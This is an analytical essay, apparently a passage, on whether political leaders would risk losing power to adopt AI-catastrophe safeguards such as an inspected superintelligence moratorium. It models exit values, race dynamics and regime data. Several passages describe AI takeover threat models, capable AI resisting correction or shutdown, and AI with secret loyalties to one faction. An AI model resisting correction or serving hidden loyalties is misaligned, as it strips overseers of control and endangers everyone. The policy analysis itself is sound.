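# Would political leaders risk losing power to prevent an AI catastrophe?

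## The choice and its terms

Some measures that could prevent an AI catastrophe would require large sacrifices from the governments that adopt them. These could include letting foreign inspectors into their data centres or giving up a technological lead over a rival. If leaders believed that AI might kill everyone or place everyone under lasting domination, would they accept such measures even if they could lose power by doing so? The choice is hardest for authoritarian rulers, many of whom have worse things to fear than electoral defeat. Elected presidents and prime ministers face it too, with a different mix of risks.

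A *leadership* is the person or small group that makes a state's highest-level decisions, as distinct from the state and its people. A *protective measure* is any step that lowers the risk of AI catastrophe. A *moratorium*, an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence, is among the most demanding of these measures, and the burden on governments is easiest to see in its case.

### The danger, and how far experts agree about it

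*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats it as a national security problem, defines it in almost the same words. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, use a more alarming test in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty counts as superintelligence any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

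*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worry starts with training, a process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers in a system until its outputs look right. Developers don't write the behaviour themselves, and nobody can yet reliably read a system's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to shut the system down, so a very capable system with the wrong goals would have an incentive to resist correction.

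Experts disagree a good deal about how likely loss of control is and how badly it would end. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call it the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and think extinction would probably follow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists human marginalisation and extinction among the possible results, but adds that loss of control need not be catastrophic. It gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread beyond anyone's control while the internet has kept working. It also notes that researchers had so far described the paths to catastrophe only in general terms.

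Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey is now three years old, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still relies on it. There are no past cases to calculate from, so these figures are best treated as informed guesses. The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical of the whole exercise, and asks how anyone can usefully define a thing that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer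 that a threat can be hard to picture without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

### What a leader can lose, and to whom

The phrase "regime survival" conflates the survival of the leader, the leader's hold on office and the survival of the *regime*, which is the set of rules and people through which a leadership holds power. One can end while another continues. Nikita Khrushchev lost his office in 1964 and lived on as a pensioner, while the Soviet regime lasted another 27 years. Mikhail Gorbachev lost both his office and the regime in 1991 and lived until 2022.

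In a human extinction, a leader would lose all of these at once. A protective measure would usually threaten only the leader's office, or at worst the regime, and how much that matters to the leader depends on what happens afterwards. A leader's *exit value* is how good life out of power would be for them, on a scale where death is 0 and staying in power is 1. A prime minister with a pension and few enemies might have an exit value near 1. A dictator whose successors would shoot him has an exit value of about 0.

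Leaders don't decide alone, either. The *winning coalition* is the group whose support a leader needs to stay in office, such as generals and party bosses in one country or donors and a good share of the voters in another. Its members have their own exit values. A general who could keep his post under the next ruler might welcome an agreement that the present ruler dreads. Likewise, a ruler might welcome an agreement that his generals dread.

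*Subjugation* is survival under the lasting domination of an AI system, or of a foreign state or domestic group that commands one. It matters which of these a leader has in mind. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence beyond our control "might itself become the hierarch" in world politics. Much of the strategic writing is about domination by a foreign state. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates a forecast by Hendrycks and colleagues that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, and so would try to stop the rival with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

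The domestic version gets less attention than it should. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises concerns about *secret loyalties*, meaning hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve one person or faction. It identifies the heads of AI projects as the main suspects, especially those who have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal only to them. Scher and colleagues estimate that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted. A head of government outside that group would risk losing power in practice, even with their constitutional authority intact.

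A leader who fears subjugation by a foreign power has a reason to race, while one who fears subjugation by AI has a reason to stop. Stopping alone would do little. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A halt that binds everyone would guard against subjugation from any source, but only if each government could check that the others were complying, and most of the political damage to leaders would come from that checking.

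### Takeover as a loss of power

An AI takeover would end the leadership's power along with everyone else's. It's easy to miss this, because the power-hungry ruler is such a natural villain in stories about AI safety. A ruler who cares about nothing except staying in power still has a reason to prevent a takeover, since a superintelligence outside human control would have no more use for a politburo than for a parliament. (Elon Musk has reportedly made this argument to Chinese officials.)

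*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes this argument about authoritarian states in particular. These states control people partly through threats, but police cannot frighten an autonomous AI agent or extract a confession from it. The paper adds that if AI delivers its promised gains, the regime will face a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens. A piece in Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly argues that AI endangers an autocrat's hold on power more than it endangers a democracy, because autocracies already have trouble getting honest feedback from the public, and an AI that tells its users what it predicts they want to hear would make that harder.

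Both are arguments with little evidence so far. *Algorithmic A-Legality* also goes too far in treating autonomous AI as impossible for any regime to align with its wishes, which experts dispute. But the case depends only on a real chance that AI escapes control and a leader who sees that he would be among the losers.

Power and safety therefore conflict only where the protective measure itself threatens power. Suppose a ruler who is otherwise secure puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% and can sign an agreement that would remove the danger completely. If signing carries a 3% chance of a coup, he should sign even if he cares only about power, because his chance of keeping it rises from 90% to 97%. If signing carries a 15% chance of a coup, his chance of keeping power falls to 85%, so a ruler who cares only about power should refuse, even though signing would be better for everyone else.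 A ruler who expects a comfortable retirement might still sign at 15%, because he would lose his job in a coup but might lose his life in a takeover.

A leader's *acceptable risk of losing power* is the highest chance of losing power that the leader would accept in return for a protective measure. It rises with the perceived danger from AI and with the exit value.

### The price of an agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement specific enough to use in assessing how much real protection would threaten a government. They say the political will for it does not exist, and no government has adopted it. They explain what each term is for, but the terms' effects on the people in office mostly have to be inferred.

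The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used) and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ceiling is below what companies were already doing in 2025. A leading state would give up its lead, a trailing state would give up its hope of overtaking, and both would face angry companies and investors.

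Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. An American president would have to defend a Chinese official's veto inside an American data centre, which opponents could easily attack in campaign advertisements. The Chinese leadership would have to justify an American veto inside Chinese data centres to its own security services. A third country would be in a worse position, because the United States and China could each veto its training runs but it could not veto theirs.

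**Research.** The draft restricts the design of better AI chips and work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Each government would set up or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The home state may sit in on the interviews, which would ease some concerns, but a security service that regards foreign contact with its scientists as espionage would still have to accept a good deal of such contact.

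**Chips.** Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. It would also hand over a register of locations and quantities, with serial numbers where it has them. A general would see this as a target list, with reason, since the proposal lists as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a government breaks its word. The possible verification methods include remote switches for turning chips off, so a government that came to run its army or its censorship on such chips would have to worry about who controls the switches.

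**Inspections and informants.** A government that suspects a hidden site in another country can request a *challenge inspection*. Once the governing council approves, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. Inspectors looking for chips may notice other things, and fear of this helped to keep inspectors out of some countries in the nuclear age. Parties would also have to offer asylum to people who report violations, and not punish such people at home. That may be the hardest clause for a police state to accept, because it would be promising to tolerate officials who pass secrets about AI to foreigners.

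**Enforcement and exit.** If there were credible evidence of a forbidden project, other parties could sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort, and a target that had signed would have promised not to retaliate. A government could withdraw on 12 months' notice but would have to surrender or disable its chip clusters, so a leader who regretted signing could not simply return to the old position.

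The draft agreement includes softer terms for the two governments whose participation matters most. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so each could block a challenge inspection on its own soil. Sensitive military and intelligence sites may get lighter physical inspection. The article on the use of force forbids using it as a pretext for regime change. These terms make the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but they also weaken its protection, because a dishonest government could use its veto to block an inspection. To compensate, the agreement lets each superpower keep checking on the other with its own intelligence services.

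Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement cedes the American lead in AI, could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that it opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, since a government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that racing ahead carries a far greater danger of the same kind. In a comparison of strategies, Barnett and Scher rate the danger of harmful lock-in (a stable global dictatorship, for example) as high for an American government crash programme and middling for a halt, even though they favour a halt.

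Some of the terms would strengthen an authoritarian leader's government at home by giving it a respectable reason to register chips and monitor scientists. The draft also allows the continued use of existing models, presumably including those that already help with surveillance. The leader would mainly give up secrecy and freedom from foreign interference. An elected leader would suffer more from falling share prices and a hostile opposition, but would usually risk losing office rather than the regime or their life.

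### Rival answers

One answer is that leaders put office first. They would accept protection only if it made them more likely to keep power than doing nothing would, whatever the consequences for everyone else. Another is that leaders weigh office against survival, and will run some risk of losing power if the danger is great enough and retirement bearable. The most hopeful answer is that they put survival first, and would accept almost any political loss once they believed the threat was real. Scher and colleagues lean towards this last view. They expect political will to follow if world leaders come to understand the risks, and think a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to produce it.

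Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. If that's right, it counts against the most hopeful answer, but it doesn't show that leaders put office first, because an official who took that risk might sincerely believe that foreign rule would be worse for the whole country. Refusing an agreement also reveals little about a leader's priorities if the leader never believed in the danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and a leader who did so would turn down even an agreement that required little sacrifice.

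Speeches won't distinguish these cases, since any leader can say that humanity comes first. A *costly signal* would be better evidence. This is an action that reveals a government's aims because a government with other aims would lose too much by taking it. Opening a secret military data centre to a rival's inspectors would probably qualify.

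## A leader's choice as a calculation

A simple model can show how the risk of losing power that a leader would accept depends on the exit value and the perceived danger from AI. The model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real ruler, and real rulers don't make this kind of calculation before signing treaties. But it gives some results that are hard to see without the arithmetic.

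### One leader and two options

As before, death counts as 0, staying in power as 1 and life out of power as the exit value, v. The leader can let the race to superintelligence continue. In that case a catastrophe kills him, along with everyone else, with probability p, and otherwise he stays in power, so racing is worth 1 − p to him. Or he can adopt a protective measure that removes the danger but costs him his office with probability q. That is worth (1 − q) + qv, which is the same as 1 − q(1 − v). He does at least as well by accepting the measure whenever

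q ≤ p/(1 − v)

The right-hand side is q*, his acceptable risk of losing power. He risks everything he has if he races, but only the difference in value between power and retirement if he chooses protection.

Suppose p is 10%. The third column of the table gives q* for four exit values, and the last column adds a rival.

| Exit value (v) | What losing power would be like | q* | q* with a 30% chance that a rival wins and removes the leader |
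|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Much worse than death | 5% | 32% |
| 0 | As bad as death | 10% | 37% |
| 0.5 | Halfway between death and power | 20% | 47% |
| 0.9 | Nearly as good as power | 100% | 100% |

Even a dictator who considers losing office as bad as dying would accept up to a 10% chance of a coup. A leader with an exit value of 0.9 would sign even if it were certain to end his career.

The same increase in v raises q* much more when v is already high. Raising v from 0 to 0.1 moves q* from 10% to only 11%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 moves q* from 50% to 100%. An offer of safe exile would therefore do little to sway a ruler with many enemies unless it were very good and he fully trusted it. A slightly better retirement could change the decision of a leader who already expects a comfortable one.

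Now add the rival. Let r be the chance that, if no catastrophe happens, another country wins the race and removes the leader. Racing is then worth (1 − p)(1 − r(1 − v)), and the acceptable risk becomes

q* = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r(1 − v))]/(1 − v)

With p at 10%, r at 30% and v at 0, q* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. The formula simplifies to p/(1 − v) + (1 − p)r, so the rival adds 27 percentage points here whatever the exit value, until q* reaches its ceiling of 100%. This is because the leader loses the same thing in a defeat abroad as in a coup at home.

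In this calculation, rivalry makes leaders much more willing to agree to limits, contrary to what people often assume, because an agreement that stops both sides also removes the danger of defeat. This holds only if the agreement actually stops the rival.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a ruler turns down an inspection agreement that carries a 15% chance of a coup. It's tempting to conclude that he cares more about office than about survival. In the version of the model without a rival, all that follows is that his q* is below 15%, and very different people could have the same q*. Each of these four has a q* of 10%:

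- a ruler who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks losing power would be much worse than death (v = −1)
- a ruler who puts it at 10% and thinks losing power would be as bad as death (v = 0)
- a leader who puts it at 5% and expects a tolerable retirement (v = 0.5)
- a leader who puts it at 1% and would hardly mind retiring (v = 0.9)

All four would refuse, so their behaviour alone doesn't show how far each is swayed by beliefs about AI and how far by the desire to keep power. The ruler who fears losing power more than death takes AI very seriously but is even more frightened of his successors. Better evidence about AI wouldn't change his decision unless he also had some protection from his enemies. For the leader who would hardly mind retiring, evidence that convinced her the danger was real might be enough to make her give up office.

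Outsiders don't know q either, because they can't see how likely the ruler thinks a coup is. He may also doubt that the agreement would work. If he thinks it would remove only half the danger, his q* halves, so a refusal can come from distrust of the inspection system. Acceptance is just as ambiguous, because a ruler who signs may think nobody could overthrow him anyway, or may want a register of every powerful chip in the country.

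A leader's motives are easier to infer from some choices than from others. If a measure carries almost no political risk, the exit value hardly matters, so a leader who still refuses it must think the danger is small, doubt that the measure would help, or expect to gain a lot from racing. A leader with a poor exit value who accepts a measure that clearly endangers his office probably either believes in the threat or cares about more than himself. Records of what happened to ousted leaders can also help estimate v, and official statements about AI can help estimate p, although governments don't always believe what they say.

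### What moves exit value and perceived danger

**Age** matters mainly because an agreement would hurt a leader politically within a few years, while a catastrophe might take longer. If the danger to the world is 10%, an 80-year-old ruler who gives himself a 40% chance of living until superintelligence arrives would put the danger to himself at 4%. If he thought only of himself and had an exit value of 0, his q* would fall from 10% to 4%.

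Few people think only of themselves, and concern for **family and legacy** can raise a leader's q*. A catastrophe that killed his children, and everyone who might have remembered him, would be worse for him than his own death, so it belongs below 0 on the scale. If he counts that further loss as equal to his own death, his q* doubles. But a leader has a lower exit value if his relatives depend on his office for their money and safety, or if he expects historians to remember him as the man who gave away his country's lead.

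**Ideology** can make the exit value negative even if nobody would harm the leader. A revolutionary might be safe in retirement but find it unbearable to watch his enemies run the country.

**A private shelter** reduces the danger to the leader without reducing it for anyone else. If he gives himself an even chance of surviving the disaster in a bunker and keeping his authority, his own chance of dying in it halves, and so does his q*. A bunker would presumably protect him better against an engineered pandemic than against a superintelligence that was still in control when he came out, but his decision depends on how well he believes it would work.

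**The hope of permanent rule** may be the most worrying of these. In the model, staying in power is worth 1 whichever option the leader picks, but it might be worth more to him if he wins the race, because he could have AI systems that watch for plots and security forces that never change sides. If he values this at 1.05, with p at 10% and v at 0, his q* falls from 10% to 5.5%. At about 1.11 it reaches zero, and he would refuse even an agreement that carried no political risk, because the better prize makes up for the 10% chance of death.

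The same can be true of an elected president as of a dictator, since he might expect superintelligence to bring enormous prosperity and a place in history. That hope depends on the winner keeping control of the system, and on the system obeying him rather than the head of his security service. A ruler who thought carefully about the risk of the system obeying someone else might value the prize at less than 1.

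### Better dead than red

During the Cold War, people argued at length about whether subjugation or extinction was worse. This choice has the same structure as the leader's, with v now standing for the value of living under a conqueror. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, wrote in 1958 that if the only alternatives were Communist domination and human extinction, domination would be the lesser evil. Campaigners for disarmament shortened this to "better red than dead", while anti-communists said "better dead than red".

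A hostile article in Christianity Today quoted Time magazine's version of the view, which Time attributed to Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee. Time said they believed that nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, but that this was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. This is a much stronger claim than Russell's own, which compared two certain outcomes, because it means accepting probable domination to avoid a merely possible war.

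Sidney Hook (1962), a philosopher and fierce anti-communist, replied in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in the magazine Partisan Review. Much of his case was about probability. He called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. The essay *Civil Defense* similarly answered the diplomat George Kennan, who had endorsed "Red than dead" in an interview, by pointing out that the United States had so far been neither.

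Hook also objected to the idea that survival at any moral cost is better than non-existence. He rejected the claim that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody survives, comparing it to excusing any conduct in a rush for the lifeboats. He argued that anyone who thought it right to resist Hitler should also think it right to resist Communism.

The part of Hook's argument most relevant to AI is about how long subjugation would last. He thought people who chose subjugation over extinction would have no real hope of freeing themselves later, because a Communist government with the world's only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any town that did not hand over its resistance fighters. A government with the only superintelligence might be even harder to overthrow, because it would need fewer human soldiers and officials who could change sides.

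Even so, the right policy depends on the odds as well as the ranking. Somebody who believes "better dead than red", and puts life under the conqueror at −1, should still accept a 5% chance of subjugation to remove a 10% chance of extinction. Somebody who puts it at 0.5 agrees with Russell's ranking, but should refuse the same trade once the chance of subjugation passes 20%. Two people with the same ranking could therefore disagree about disarmament because they disagree about the odds, and Hook's dispute with the disarmers was partly of that kind.

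Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, later proposed a rule for choices where nobody can put reliable numbers on the dangers. If two possible disasters are comparably bad, he argued, it can be rational to choose the course less likely to lead to either one. He used this rule to defend nuclear deterrence, since he thought war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after one-sided disarmament. The rule doesn't help people who think extinction is vastly worse than subjugation, for instance because it would prevent future generations from existing.

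The value of v also depends on who ranks the outcomes. A party official whom the conqueror would shoot has a much lower v than a farmer who would go on farming under new rulers. When officials say that their country would rather die than submit, they may be describing their own prospects rather than the country's.

### Two states in a race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include this ranking as a variable in a model of two competing states. They argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, contrary to the common view that each state is better off racing whatever the other does. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

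The model uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One state is the frontrunner and the other the laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. A state that paused and then wins does so safely. The variables are:

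- Δ, the frontrunner's lead in capability, which is 0 when the two are level
- σ, technological uncertainty, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- s, the level of safety, which is 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race
- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the benefit of a safe win

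A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. If the winner loses control, both states get −C.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when they are level. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, which raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to about 82% when the states are level.

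Take two level states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1). If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause wins 82% of the time, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so it can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If C is 0, that comes to about 0.7, and cheating pays. As C rises, cheating pays less, until the state does better by keeping to the pause. In general, a state sticks to a mutual pause when

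C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1

where P_lose is its chance of losing if both make the same choice. Here that is 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. In other words, a catastrophe has to be worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the difference between victory and defeat.

Pausing alone is much harder to justify. The threshold rises to about 8.9, because a state that pauses while its rival races cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. The reduction is small because the careless rival will probably win.

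These thresholds produce what Roussel and colleagues call four "worlds". For level states on the settings above:

- Below 1.6, both states race (**Preemption**).
- Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does (**Safe Harmony**).
- In between, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race (**Trust**). This is where inspections and diplomacy could make the difference.

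The fourth world, **Subversion**, arises only when one state is well ahead. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, it pauses once C passes about 1.0, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because its best chance of catching up is to cut corners while the frontrunner is being careful. On these numbers, the government that is behind would be harder to persuade to pause than the one ahead.

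A smaller gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold for a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could have that effect. Doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers the threshold to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues take this to mean that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible encourages states to pause. But in their formulas somebody always wins, and a higher σ only brings the odds closer to even, so the model doesn't really test what states would do if they thought it possible that nobody would succeed.

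Suppose a leader thinks catastrophe is no worse than losing. In a winner-takes-all contest, that means C = 0, and by the formula he should keep to a mutual pause only if his chance of losing is below about 19%. His rival's chance of losing would then be above about 81%, so a rival who felt the same way about defeat would break the pause.

A leader could easily be in this position even if his country were not. For a leader who cares only about his own fate and would lose office if a rival won, C equals v/(1 − v), where v is his exit value. If the victors would shoot him, C is 0, no matter how much worse a catastrophe would be for his people than defeat. He would need an exit value of at least 0.61 to reach the threshold of 1.6, and about 0.9 to pause alone.

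Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single rational actor, but acknowledge that in reality there are "nested games" inside it. Their example is the United States, where the ruling party also competes to keep the presidency every four years and may make short-term decisions that conflict with the nation's long-term interests.

These results are gloomier than those of the one-leader model, in which a ruler with an exit value of 0 accepted up to a 37% chance of losing power. They differ because an agreement ends the contest in the one-leader model, while a pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues only makes the contest safer. Somebody still wins, so a ruler in a level race has a 50% chance of losing even if everyone complies. If the agreement instead froze the contest and left both governments where they were, a ruler with C = 0 would keep to it as long as he valued his present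 position at about 70% or more of victory. Frightened rulers should therefore find a moratorium with no winner much more attractive than a pause that only delays someone's victory.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Most of this evidence suggests that more people think a catastrophe is possible, not that they think it would be worse. It is also better evidence of what researchers and the public believe than of what the few people who would sign an agreement believe. The perceived likelihood of a catastrophe does matter in their model, though. If the chance of catastrophe from racing were 5% instead of 15%, the threshold for a mutual pause between level states would be about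 2.9 instead of 1.6.

The paper lists several other simplifications. The game has only one round and two players, and it ends when one player builds superintelligence, although the other might go on to build its own. Adding more countries would probably leave less room for a moratorium, according to the paper.

### Rulers who block useful change

The best-known model of the game inside a country is about industrialisation, not AI. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) try to explain why some nineteenth-century governments resisted industrialisation, even though it would have made their countries richer and given the rulers more to tax. They argue that rulers block useful changes when they fear that the upheaval will unseat them, and call this the political replacement effect.

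In the model, a ruler decides whether to allow or block a reform that multiplies output by α. The people see his choice and then decide whether to replace him. Their decision depends partly on μ, which measures how hard he is to remove. A second parameter, γ, measures how much safer he is if he leaves the old order alone. His chance of staying in power is ½ + μ if he allows the reform and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it, with both limited to between 0 and 1. The α − 1 is subtracted because people resent a ruler who denies them the gains.

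The ruler multiplies his chance of staying by what power would then be worth, and picks the better option. Suppose the reform raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and γ is 3. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one that Acemoglu and Robinson prove:

| Ruler | μ | Chance of staying if he reforms | Chance of staying if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 50% | 40% | Reform |
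| Fairly secure | 0.2 | 70% | 100% | Block |
| Very secure | 0.45 | 95% | 100% | Reform |

A weak ruler reforms because the people will probably throw him out if he doesn't. A very secure ruler also reforms, because upheaval is unlikely to hurt him and the extra revenue is worth the small risk. The ruler in between blocks reform because he has a good hold on power but could lose it.

Rulers are also more likely to block if power brings them large rents, meaning income they would lose along with office. They are less likely to block if a more advanced country might invade, since a ruler who keeps his country backward could lose everything to a foreign army.

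Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to historical cases, although they call their interpretations speculative. Tsar Nicholas I, whose officials feared that industry would bring political change, allowed only one railway line in Russia between 1825 and 1855. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The British aristocracy, which was more secure in power and had less to lose from change, did not block industrialisation. Russia changed course after its defeat in the Crimean War, when Alexander II decided that backwardness had become the greater danger. The industrialisation that followed brought unrest in the cities and then the revolution of 1905, which bore out the fears of Nicholas's officials.

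If we treat an AI agreement that admits foreign inspectors as the "reform" in the model, the rulers most likely to refuse it would be those who are fairly secure but not completely so. More authoritarian rulers would therefore not always be less cooperative. But the analogy is weakest for rulers who face strong competition. The weak ruler in the table reforms because people can see the gains and will punish him for withholding them, whereas people can't see a catastrophe that an agreement has prevented. Acemoglu and Robinson show that as the gain from a reform shrinks towards nothing, rulers block it whenever it makes them less secure, unless they are so entrenched that they can't lose power at all. Voters who already believed in the danger might reward an elected leader for signing, but the leader would have little to show other voters.

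The model also leaves out the risk of catastrophe. A nineteenth-century ruler who blocked railways made his country poorer but didn't risk extinction. If that risk is included, the fairly secure ruler changes his mind once it is high enough. For example, if an agreement brought no visible gain and cut his chance of staying in power from 100% to 70%, he would sign once he put the chance of catastrophe above 30%. This assumes that a deposed ruler gets nothing (an exit value of 0). Acemoglu and Robinson don't think anyone could buy such a ruler off, because no one could credibly promise to compensate him after he lost power. Anyone who offered a dictator a safe retirement in exchange for his signature would face the same problem.

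A ruler might also see AI itself as the threat to his power at home, and want to stop it for the same reason that Francis I stopped the railway. His fear of losing power would then make him more likely to support a moratorium. Russia's experience after the Crimean War suggests that he couldn't hold out alone for long, because he would eventually fear a rival with better technology more than he feared his own subjects. An agreement that also bound the rival would let him keep blocking AI.

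## Statistics on leaders who risk losing office or life

How much a leader would risk to stay in office depends partly on what happens to leaders who lose it. Political scientists have recorded these outcomes for most of the world's countries, so we can replace some of the invented exit values used so far with rough estimates. The records also help us test whether leaders who fear a bad end take bigger gambles than leaders who expect a quiet retirement.

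### What happens to leaders who lose power

Much of this research draws on Archigos, a dataset that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza (2009) presented in *Introducing Archigos*. One version covers more than 3,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004. It lists how each leader gained and lost power and what happened to them afterwards.

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, used records of this kind for 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. He counted a loss of office as *regular* if it followed the country's rules or customs, as when a leader loses an election or reaches a term limit. *Irregular* removals are mostly coups, revolts and assassinations. He looked at each leader's fate only in the first year after leaving office, because a later punishment might be a response to something the leader did after that loss of office.

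| How the leader lost office | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death | Number of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 1,298 |
| Irregular | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% | 473 |

Leaders who lost power irregularly were about ten times as likely to suffer exile, prison or death. Even so, most were alive a year later. The 18% who died presumably include leaders assassinated in office, whose deaths were not a punishment for losing power.

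Leaders of mixed regimes, which fall between autocracy and democracy, face a higher risk of irregular removal than leaders of either autocracies or democracies. For leaders who came to office regularly and kept the peace, Goemans estimates a five-year risk of about 23% in mixed regimes, 14% in autocracies, 9% in presidential democracies and 5% in parliamentary democracies.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They call a regime *personalist* if one man has wide discretion over policy and appointments. They judge this partly by who controls the security services and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. In personalist regimes, 69% of leaders who lost power were exiled, were jailed or died. The figure was 37% in regimes run by a dominant party, with monarchs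 and military rulers in between.

Except in military regimes, leaders also fared worse if the regime fell with them. If the regime survives, a former leader's old allies usually decide what happens to him, but if it collapses, the decision passes to his enemies. It then matters a great deal who takes over. This table gives the share of leaders who escaped exile, prison and death after their regimes collapsed:

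| Type of regime that fell | Followed by another dictatorship | Followed by democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Personalist dictators had the worst prospects even when democrats replaced them. Geddes and colleagues suggest this is because these rulers leave behind no professional army or well-developed party that could hold the new government to a promise of immunity.

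A party leader whose colleagues pushed him out for admitting foreign inspectors would therefore probably fare better than one whose concessions brought down the regime. China is the obvious current example of party rule, but Xi Jinping has concentrated more power in himself than his recent predecessors did, so the figures for party regimes may overstate his prospects.

### Exit values from real fates

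Calculating an exit value from these fates requires guessing how bad each one is. Suppose a leader values a safe retirement at 0.8, exile at 0.5, prison at 0.2 and, as before, death at 0. At the rates Goemans found, the exit value is then about 0.77 for an elected leader who would lose office through regular procedures and about 0.40 for a dictator who would lose it in a coup.

If both leaders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, the elected leader would accept up to a 43% chance of losing power for a measure that removed the danger, and the dictator up to 17%. If the dictator thought prison no better than death and exile only a little better (0.2), his exit value would fall to about 0.24, and he would accept at most a 13% chance of losing power.

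So the typical dictator in these records has more to fear from losing office than an elected leader does, but his exit value is some way from the 0 assigned to the ruler in the earlier examples. A particular dictator's exit value might still be close to 0, for instance if he had massacred the relatives of his most likely successors.

Although 92% of leaders who left office by regular means went unpunished, leaving that way may be more dangerous for other leaders. Rulers who expected punishment had good reason not to leave voluntarily, so those who did mostly had little to fear. A dictator with many enemies couldn't get the same odds just by calling an election and losing it.

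### Gambling for resurrection

Many dictators face a serious risk of losing office. Geddes and colleagues report that forced exits come after about seven years on average, and that military rulers lose power at a rate of 16 to 20% a year. A leader who expects to fall might see a risky race to superintelligence as his best chance of staying in office.

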